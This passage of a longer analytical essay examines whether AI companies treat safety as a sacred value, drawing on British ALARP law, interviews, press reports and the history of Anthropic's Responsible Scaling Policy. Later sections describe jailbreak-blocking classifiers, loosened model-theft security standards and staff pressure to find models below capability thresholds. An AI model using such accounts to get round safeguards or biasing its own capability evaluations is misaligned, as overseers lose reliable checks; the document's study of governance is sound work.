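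In Los Angeles, a jury punished General Motors after seeing a memo that made such a computation. English law faults an employer for not making one. The employer must also prove that a precaution would cost too much, so the precaution goes ahead in doubtful cases. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), written for pipeline operators, summarizes the regulator's view as an inequality. A measure is not worth taking if

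cost / benefit > DF,

where DF is the disproportion factor. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets DF at 1. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, describes rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They set a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Slides from UKOPA (2006) say that the factor is rarely above about 30.

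Suppose a chemical tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exploding and killing ten workers, and a shut-off system would remove that risk for 25 years. The system would prevent

10 × 25 / 10,000 = 0.025 expected deaths.

If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £50,000 (ignoring damage to the plant and the fact that some of the benefit comes years later). The system costs £120,000, or 2.4 times the benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 3, the company could refuse only if the system cost more than £150,000, so it has to install it. NICE's range for a year of healthy life is a similar kind of price, but the factor favours safety.

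Cost is weighed against risk only when the risk is below an upper limit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions according to a person's annual chance of dying from them.

| Annual risk of death | For workers | For the public | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances |
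| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | Take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, beyond keeping the risk low |

The limits for the unacceptable region provide much of the protection people want from a sacred value, since no ordinary amount of profit justifies an exception. Suppose an AI model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each member of the public would face ten times the highest risk that HSE tolerates, so the company could not release the model however much it would earn. The limit for such a disaster should presumably be far stricter, because HSE regards an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

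Below the upper limit, people can say openly that some risk remains. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that harm will sometimes occur even when a company has done everything the law requires, and calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people". It also allows a company to relax its controls if good evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than people believed. Under such a rule, an AI company could switch to a faster test if it found that the test was as good as its old one.

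### Objections to the British test

Nobody has settled how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. HSE has no formula and says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count. Some lawyers doubt that the word "gross" belongs in the test. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the British safety magazine SHP, points out that Edwards was a claim for compensation, not a criminal case, and came 25 years before the law that now governs workplace safety. It also reports that Lord Mance criticized the test as an unjustified addition to the words of the law when Britain's highest court examined it in 2011, in a case about workers' hearing loss.

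Trade unions have criticized the British standard as too weak. ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute, describes two road workers who died when the lighting tower they were moving touched an overhead power cable. The tower could extend to 9.1 meters, and the cables were 7.5 meters above the ground. Courts acquitted their employer because it had done what was "reasonably practicable". An accident doesn't prove that an employer took too few precautions, but the phrase can understandably sound like an excuse to the families. The European Commission also challenged the standard as too weak, but lost in the European Court of Justice in 2007.

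The nuclear industry complains that the "reasonably practicable" test has become too strict in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which advised the British government, reported in its interim findings that the way people interpret the test encourages risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions, which adds to costs and delays. Its final report, in November 2025, called for a more proportionate approach. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects this to matter well beyond nuclear power. The government has accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle and plans to implement them by the end of 2027, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Requiring people to weigh safety against cost therefore does not guarantee that they will do so calmly, and a government that wants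 cheaper power stations can press for a looser rule.

Poor estimates are a bigger problem for AI. If the tank's chance of exploding were 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the shut-off system's benefit would be £500,000, and even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require it. At 1 in 100,000, the benefit would be £5,000, and the cost would be 24 times the benefit. HSE asks companies to check how much their answer changes when they vary such assumptions, and does not let them rely on the calculation alone. It expects them to start from established good practice, which may not exist for a new technology.

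If the invented AI company's six weeks of testing, which would cost $1 billion, lower the chance of a catastrophe by only one in 100,000, the tests cost 20 times what they are worth. The company could skip them with a factor of 10 but would have to run them with a factor of 30. If the tests lower the chance by one in 10,000, they cost only twice what they are worth, and the company would have to run them even with a factor of 3. A large factor protects the public against moderate errors in the estimate, but estimates for an AI catastrophe could differ by far more than that.

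Companies can also manipulate the calculation. The owner of the tank could claim that the shut-off system would last 15 years instead of 25. This would reduce the estimated benefit to £30,000, a quarter of the cost, and under a disproportion factor of 3 the owner would not have to install the system. In Britain, an HSE inspector can challenge the claim by asking how long similar systems have lasted. An AI company that balances safety against other goals under its own policy, as Anthropic now does, largely makes its own estimates. An outside body could limit the manipulation by setting the disproportion factor and the value of preventing harm before the company has a particular model to release.

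## How people in AI companies speak about safety and trade-offs

Holding safety sacred can protect or mislead an AI company, but it is not obvious that people in these companies do hold it sacred. Based on work by Tetlock and colleagues, we would expect people who do to refuse to compare safety with money, get angry with anyone who makes the comparison, and reaffirm the value after someone questions it. Calling safety the top priority doesn't show that someone holds it sacred, because people who give it a large but finite weight would also call it that.

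### Denying a conflict or leaving it to others

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, report 57 interviews with 44 people who work with AI. Thirty of the interviews took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and 13 people took part in both years. The first author found the participants through the public attendee lists of LinkedIn events about AI. Most were managers, data scientists, researchers or software engineers, and half lived in the United States. One was a researcher at a leading AI lab, but few of the others seem to have worked at one.

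The interviewer asked people at AI companies whether they saw any trade-offs between goals they cared about. Some named familiar ones, such as the trade-off between a model's fairness and its accuracy. Others denied that there were any, or talked only about how their goals supported one another, even when the interviewer asked again. A man whom the study calls Davood said in 2023 that he saw no conflict between behaving ethically and making money, because nobody would use a model they could not trust. He may be right about a customer service chatbot, since a buyer will notice if it insults people. But his argument fails when the harm falls on people who didn't buy the model, such as when someone uses it to build a weapon.

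Another participant, Melissa, rejected the interviewer's word "sacrifice" and preferred to talk about which priorities were most urgent. Her reaction looks most like a taboo, although "sacrifice" is a loaded word and ranking priorities also involves comparing them.

Those who did see trade-offs consistently thought somebody else should make them. Diana expected companies to hire people from outside the field to do this. Marco, who had a senior job in AI policy, said his part was to tell others which goals conflicted and assure them, "We will not be holding either choice against you." Erik was more willing to act himself. He said he had blocked his company from automating a university's scholarship decisions for a government.

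These interviews are consistent with Fiske and Tetlock's expectation that people will obscure taboo trade-offs or leave them to others. They are also consistent with other explanations, since an engineer may leave a decision to others because she has no authority to make it, or because nobody knows what the consequences will be. Anthis and colleagues do not count how many participants denied having to make trade-offs, and they describe no outrage at the question. Many of the examples concerned bias and privacy, not catastrophes. One participant said that he stops listening when he hears words like "catastrophic", which suggests that he does not hold safety from catastrophe sacred.

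### Weighing safety in public

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares safety with other goods more openly than a strict taboo would allow. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He was referring to people who, when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He also rejected the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because in practice that idea leads to a backlash. He wrote that governments should impose the smallest burden that does the job, since their rules can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. He would support much stronger measures if there were stronger evidence of imminent danger.

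However, Amodei was writing there about rules for everyone. He called companies' voluntary safety measures "a no-brainer". The phrase could mean that the measures' benefits obviously exceed their costs, or that nobody should need to work out the costs. A sacred value would be easiest to see in these measures, because Anthropic pays for them itself.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was narrowing the range of possible actions and striking down anyone who spoke too plainly. A warning against religious thinking can itself create a taboo. If an engineer says that all training should stop, her colleagues could dismiss her as a "doomer" without examining her evidence. The company's commercial plans would then be protected in the way people usually expect a sacred value to protect safety.

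Amodei has also given numerical estimates of the danger. In a 2022 memo, he gave a 20% to 30% chance that AI with general human-level abilities would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. In a June 2026 interview, he put the chance that AI would lead to a collapse of civilization at 10% to 25%, according to a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). He said in the same interview that delaying the public release of Mythos, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, had clearly cost Anthropic money. Amodei has described both the risks and the costs without saying how much revenue he would give up to reduce the risk by a given amount.

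The Information's August 2026 profile, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, describes a meeting at which a director suggested improving AI's image by publicizing benefits such as new drugs. Amodei rejected the idea on the spot because Anthropic, unlike earlier technology companies that had done this, was dealing with an existential matter. The company later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. This was an unusual way to promote a chatbot, but it also presented Anthropic as taking the danger more seriously than its rivals do.

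In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training advanced models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that two Anthropic employees publicly supported him, speaking for themselves and not the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, said that people keep building AI systems anyway because of competitive pressure.

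Someone who held safety sacred could not accept a 10% chance of extinction in return for a salary. They could accept it if they believed the danger would be greater without them, though the choice would be tragic because both options put safety at risk. Staff who see their work this way never face a taboo trade-off between safety and money, however much the company makes. Whether they are right depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, and its employees have a strong financial interest in believing that stopping would increase the danger.

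Amodei came closest to absolute language on the day of Anthropic's share sale, when he promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He set no limit on the cost. But he and his colleagues will judge how much confidence is enough, and revenue could influence that judgment.

### Asking applicants about the stock price

Anthropic tests applicants' attitude to money in a culture interview, which every applicant has, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that could reduce revenue. The questions may differ because interviewers do not follow a full script. One applicant wrote on an anonymous website for employees, "I was honest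 and said no", and added that they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. They wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

The closest thing to evidence that Anthropic penalizes people for weighing safety against money is one anonymous applicant's impression of a stranger's facial expression. It is also unclear when the company began asking applicants the question. Two former employees told Mills that it had not previously been part of the hiring process, but applicants had written about it by 2025. A source told her that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so the company may have added the question because it could no longer assume that applicants shared its attitude to safety.

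Applicants can also learn what to say. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews. In a made-up example, 30 of 100 applicants would truly accept the loss and say so. If 7 of the other 70 pretend, 81% of the people who give the expected answer mean it. If coaching leads 42 of those 70 to pretend, the share falls to 42%. The company would hear the expected answer almost twice as often and learn much less from it.

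Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in the fall of 2022, recalls a similar pressure when about 40 people worked in its office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he describes someone saying at lunch that everyone was there because they worried about AI ending humanity. When a colleague replied that some people just thought the technology was cool, there was an awkward pause and the subject changed. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote to the staff that it set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. Vendrov warns that he was a junior employee, is giving the gist of conversations from memory, and remembers emotional moments best.

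His account also contains evidence against a taboo on weighing safety against revenue. He found the leaders very responsive to criticism. He also learned that the company planned to automate customer support to raise money, train bigger models and do more research, and nobody seemed embarrassed by this. People in that office thought it shameful to want to get rich, but not to want the company to earn more. Staff who felt this way might turn down a bonus for finishing a safety test early and still agree to shorten the test if the extra revenue would pay for research.

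### What growth and wealth may have changed

By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture on the day of the share sale. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. That aim gives staff a reason to emphasize cases in which safety and money do not conflict, although the reply does not deny that they sometimes do.

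The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has worked there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If so, about half the staff arrived after mid-February 2026 and can know about the company's early sacrifices only from stories. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, new employees would use the decisions they hear about to infer what the company values.

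They also have far more to lose than the people at that lunch. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's opening share price on the first day of trading made the average employee worth $59 million on paper. The price has since fallen a good deal, but a question about the stock going to zero is no longer hypothetical for them.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and many employees have made pledges too. Vendrov's recruiter asked him to promise two-thirds, and he could not tell whether the job depended on it. D'Ancona puts the total that might go to good causes at $390 billion at the opening price. Pledging shares is an expensive way to show that one is not there for the money, so it looks like good evidence that people are reaffirming the value. But it can also weaken the taboo, because an employee who has pledged half her shares can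 think of a delay as taking money from sick children instead of from herself. That turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, which is easier to accept.

Most other signs of reaffirmation are also found at many companies with no sacred values. For example, Anthropic's careers page uses the word "mission" six times in and around its description of the interview process, and Amodei speaks to the whole staff twice a month. Tetlock and colleagues predicted more specifically that people will work harder for a value after seeing someone threaten it. Researchers could look for this at Anthropic by checking whether more staff volunteered for safety projects in the weeks after the company relaxed a rule.

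### Who gets angry

The clearest anger at Anthropic comes from people outside it, including some former allies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI.

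Some of this criticism resembles the reaction to Robert, the hospital manager, because the critics feel that people who promised to protect them have been weighing their lives against a business. They may equally just think the company is dangerous. Nobody seems to have asked the protesters whether they would still object if the risk were one in a million, which would help to show which explanation is right.

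### Religious words

Journalists and officials often describe Anthropic as if it were a religion, and its staff sometimes do the same. The table shows who used some of these words and what they described. The remarks by the investor, the former OpenAI executive and the employee come from *The Information*. The employees' nickname for Amodei's talks and the hiring manager's text message come from a *Washington Post* report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length. Bucar used her term in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (*Time*, 2026).

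| Who | Words | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees | "Dario Vision Quests" | Amodei's talks to staff |
| An Anthropic employee | Able to see the future | Amodei |
| An Anthropic hiring manager | "are you ready for the cult" | The culture interview |
| An investor in Anthropic | More a religious leader than a chief executive | Amodei |
| A former OpenAI executive | Like a priesthood | Amodei's safety team at OpenAI |
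| Emil Michael, a US defense official | "God-complex" | Amodei |
| d'Ancona | "cult" | Anthropic |
| Nolan's headline | "True believers" | Some of Anthropic's staff |
| Bucar | "eschatology" | Technology leaders' beliefs about the future |

Nearly all of these words are about a leader, a group or a forecast, and none of them shows that anyone refuses to trade safety for money. People who revere their chief executive may let him make any trade-off, while an engineer with no interest in visions of the future might refuse to skip a test for any amount of money. Staff also seem to have used the words partly as jokes, which suggests some distance from the belief, though joking can also be a safe way to complain about it. The outsiders' words are better evidence of how much the company irritates them. Michael, for example, was in a dispute with Amodei over military use of Claude.

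### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The executive's remark about a priesthood was about a conflict over money. In 2019 Amodei's team at OpenAI worried that GPT-3, a language model the company had not yet trained, might reach general human-level ability. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months, according to The Information. Some people at OpenAI evidently gave safety great weight, and a colleague resented them for it. Amodei and six others then left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Departures like theirs can leave a company with fewer people who would object to a trade-off, even if nobody there changes their mind.

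In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also made an unusually strong promise. If a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. People who ranked safety above winning might well write such a rule. However, the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so the promise was less fixed than it sounds.

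Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He was objecting to how much weight the company gave safety, and someone who accepts trade-offs could make that objection as easily as someone who thinks trade-offs are forbidden.

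We have less evidence about Google DeepMind, which is part of a much larger company. Press reports said that DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, which suggests that they did not want to leave certain decisions to commercial managers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who worked elsewhere in Google, left in 2023 so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, though he said that Google had acted responsibly. His departure suggests that employees there felt they had to consider the company's interests before speaking, but it is weak evidence about whether their colleagues held safety sacred.

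### Wanting to be the good ones

On this evidence, the leaders of Anthropic do not hold safety sacred in the strict sense, because they publicly weigh it against the costs of regulation and the danger from rivals. Some early staff may have held it sacred, but the only evidence is one man's memories and a few accounts of job interviews. Anger is well documented only among outsiders and former employees. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a handful of documents and resignations is too little evidence to settle the question.

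People at Anthropic may hold other beliefs sacred. The Washington Post, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen people, reported that staff treat certain beliefs as obvious and righteous: that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. The belief that safety matters more than money is not among them. A former employee described a pervasive feeling that Anthropic's people were the responsible ones, and that for this reason "it's responsible to acquire more power".

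Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, argues that people at Anthropic will generally do whatever increases the company's power, provided that it does not make them look like the bad guys. He believes they sincerely want to be good, both in their own eyes and in the judgment of history, and he says the company has made serious sacrifices for this. But he thinks thousands of people can coordinate only around what they can all recognize as good, not around what is actually good.

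The venture capitalist Bill Gurley accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that would hurt its competitors, writing to The Information that with a "virtuous" mission "you can rationalize all types of behaviors". Brad Carson, who runs a political nonprofit that Anthropic supports, answered that critics of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are largely people who envy his success. Both men have interests in the dispute, and neither offered a way to tell whether a safety argument is sincere.

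If Vendrov is right, Anthropic's staff would resist an act that plainly looks bad, such as helping to build autonomous weapons, much more firmly than a research program that looks responsible but may be more dangerous. Their standard would also depend on other companies, because he thinks they mainly need to look no worse than Sam Altman. They could then accept more risk every year and still think well of themselves, as long as a rival accepted even more.

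## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic once had a written rule that should have limited this kind of drift. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, the company promised to stop training and releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. In his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, describes in unusual detail how the old rule affected the company's work and complains that people had come to treat it as a "sacred cow".

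### How the promise worked

The policy consisted of if-then rules. Each rule began with a capability threshold, which described something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as significantly helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model passed the threshold, Anthropic had to have a certain set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The weapons threshold required ASL-3, which included filters against dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarized the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

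Suppose tests in March showed a new model had passed the threshold, and engineers needed until June to finish the filters. Because the promise was a fixed limit, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back for three months, and no manager could have argued that the revenue justified an earlier release.

Anthropic defined the early safety levels in detail but deliberately left those from ASL-4 upward mostly blank (Anthropic, 2026). It hoped that the rule would make its staff finish safeguards faster, that competitors would copy it, and that governments would act once a model passed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

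The promise always had an escape clause, in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to regulate.

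The escape clause depended on what rivals did and did not allow exceptions for money. Any exception would have weighed one danger against another, which made it a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one. Using the clause might also have been humiliating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, and advised that a company using an escape clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

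### Changes before 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three times before withdrawing the promise, and several of the changes gave the company more flexibility. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists them. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. In March 2025 it added new thresholds but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

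On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders the standard had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a foreign state's influence. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect that month.

The company had a reasonable argument for this. It thought that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to get it by tricking the public model than by using a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal the model. But it arrived at this argument just before it had to meet the standard. People who distrust flexible rules expect changes at such moments, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had learned something or was making its own test easier.

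### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. The table compares it with the old policy, based on the policy text and Williams and Freund's analysis.

| | Before February 24, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are missing | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Start high, and lower them if rivals do less | Start lower, and raise them if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
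| Security against hackers working for foreign states | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards already in place | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Also Risk Reports on the overall danger, every three to six months |

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals with target dates. In a Risk Report, the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Treating safety as a sacred value would rule out such an open comparison. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the explanation is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve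 the report.

Two promises to delay survived, and both depend on competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it has lost its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

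By July 8, 2026, when version 3.4 took effect, the company had revised the policy four more times. In April it made clear that it might pause even when neither promise applied. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The July version narrowed the requirement to give staff an unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

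### The company's reasons

The main argument in Anthropic's policy was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would no longer be able to do safety research that mattered. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it withdrew the promise because it expected a conflict with its rivals, not because a particular pause had become too great a sacrifice.

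Anthropic had also found that thresholds were hard to apply. By early 2026 its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a test does not mean that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory, so the company could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had adopted the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but it could hardly persuade a government to restrict the whole industry on such evidence.

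Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that no company could yet protect a model against the most capable states and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Testimony from the man who led the change

Karnofsky emphasizes flaws in the policy's design more than competition, and he speaks for himself, not for Anthropic. He is an employee, is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he has reasons to present it as an improvement. But he also helped invent policies of this kind, and his criticism of the old one is partly an admission of his own mistakes.

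He credits the old policy with one partial success, making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, which means wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for material about chemical and biological weapons. Many other people then had to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that run the models and keep them cheap to run. Somebody had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide which customers to exempt. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks.

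Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some teams would have prioritized this, and the protection would have been weak. Anthropic's May 2025 report on the safeguards also had a lasting effect, because when staff considered loosening a safeguard, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

This is good evidence that a rule can help safety work compete with other priorities in an AI company, but weaker evidence that treating safety as sacred does. Karnofsky thinks most of the benefit came from everyone knowing that the company had publicly set a goal and that its leaders supported it. He does not think the policy ever made people sacrifice everything else to that goal, and he is glad it didn't. He is also unsure whether protection against these particular jailbreaks deserved so much effort. A commenter under his post doubted that this work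 had achieved much, and estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model in about ten hours. The commenter also said they had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

His account of security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few impressive measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. He also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

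The worst problems came with ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Anyone who concluded that a model had passed a threshold might stop the company's main work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track.

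Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments under this pressure, so his testimony is evidence only that people felt pushed toward a convenient answer. But people often don't notice when pressure slightly biases their judgment, so he could be wrong.

His complaint about the "sacred cow" is that when he tried to fix these problems, many people regarded any move toward a less binding policy as dishonorable. He wanted them to ask whether the new rules were better. He writes that he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how people would treat later changes. An easily missed drawback of treating a rule as sacred is that other companies that watched the dispute may now promise less from the start.

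### Risk reduction per unit of "business pain"

Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain" rather than strict commitments. He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, but he thinks measures that heavily burden the business for little benefit would wear out the people who care about safety and turn others against it. In a footnote he rejects the attitude that "Business needs have approximately no value compared to risk reduction", which is close to holding safety sacred. He argues that a company with this attitude would fall behind and its rivals would not copy its methods.

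The table shows how his approach would rank three measures. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Fall in the chance of a catastrophe | Cost to the business | Fall per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor how staff use unreleased models | 3 in 10,000 | $100 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| Block more kinds of dangerous request | 4 in 10,000 | $200 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Secure models against the most capable states | 10 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 0.1 in 10,000 |

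With $300 million, the company could take the first two measures and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 7 in 10,000. If a rule required it to start with state-proof security, it would spend more than 30 times as much for a benefit less than 1.5 times as large. Any company with a limited safety budget should want to know this, but it wouldn't find out if such comparisons were taboo.

But the ranking does not determine how large the budget should be. A company that monitored its staff and took no other measure would achieve the best ratio in the table and the smallest total benefit. Even if its models were unacceptably dangerous without security that could withstand state attackers, the ranking would give it no reason to withhold them. New Zealand's conservation managers used a similar formula safely because somebody else had set their budget. Anthropic sets its own, and most of the people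 who might suffer from a catastrophe have no say in it. Under the old policy, the required level of safety determined how much the company had to give up, but nothing in the new policy determines this.

### The case against dropping the promise

People outside Anthropic relied on the promise, and its employees encouraged them to. The same commenter under Karnofsky's post had accused the company of breaking an earlier, vaguer commitment not to push AI capabilities forward. The commenter wrote that employees replied more than a dozen times that the RSP was the real commitment and bound the company like Ulysses at the mast. Other critics said that people had chosen jobs because of the RSP.

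Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the promise was binding. He also notes that the company always had the right to revise the policy, and he told critics that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what or who had relied on it. Such examples would be hard to collect, since someone who dropped an objection in 2024 after a reassuring conversation probably left no record. Observers tend to judge leaders harshly for giving up a moral position, even for good reasons, but these critics had grounds for complaint beyond the change of position. If employees used the promise to answer objections, Anthropic gained trust from it during the years when it was easy to keep.

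The timing also counts against the company. The promise required little sacrifice while the necessary safeguards were achievable, and Anthropic withdrew it when its leaders expected a long pause. The commenter had predicted this, telling employees that Anthropic could not protect its models against states and would change the requirement before having to meet it. Many of them replied that the commenter didn't understand security. A limit that a company keeps only until it requires a large sacrifice gives no protection against the largest temptations, when it is most needed.

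Karnofsky answers that the protection was never real. He does not believe that any leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, and he thinks that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have set a worse example. He may well be right, but if so, the employees who described the promise as binding were wrong about their own company. The promise, whatever it did for jailbreak resistance, would also not have changed the most important decision, which was whether to pause.

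Critics can accept Karnofsky's description of the pressure on risk assessments and still reject his remedy. If staff are tempted to call a model harmless because the truth would hurt the company, the company can remove that consequence or let somebody else make the assessment. Anthropic mostly did the first. It must have outsiders review a Risk Report only if a model is highly capable and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. Karnofsky explains that few organizations are qualified, that many have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff, and that the company would have little recourse against an unfair reviewer. These are good reasons to begin with trials, but a company that wanted to avoid outside review could give the same ones.

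Motivated reasoning can still affect decisions under the new policy, but at a different point. Staff no longer have to argue that a model falls below a threshold to keep working, but they must argue that its benefits justify its risks. That question is vaguer, so a biased answer will be harder to detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds that the company sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and at other times is deeply disappointing. If that description is fair, people have reason to want a limit that does not depend on how the company behaves at the time.

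### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without the safeguards would have caused a scandal, whereas few people will notice if Anthropic admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. A real pause could also have alerted governments to the danger. However, Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause allowed it not to.

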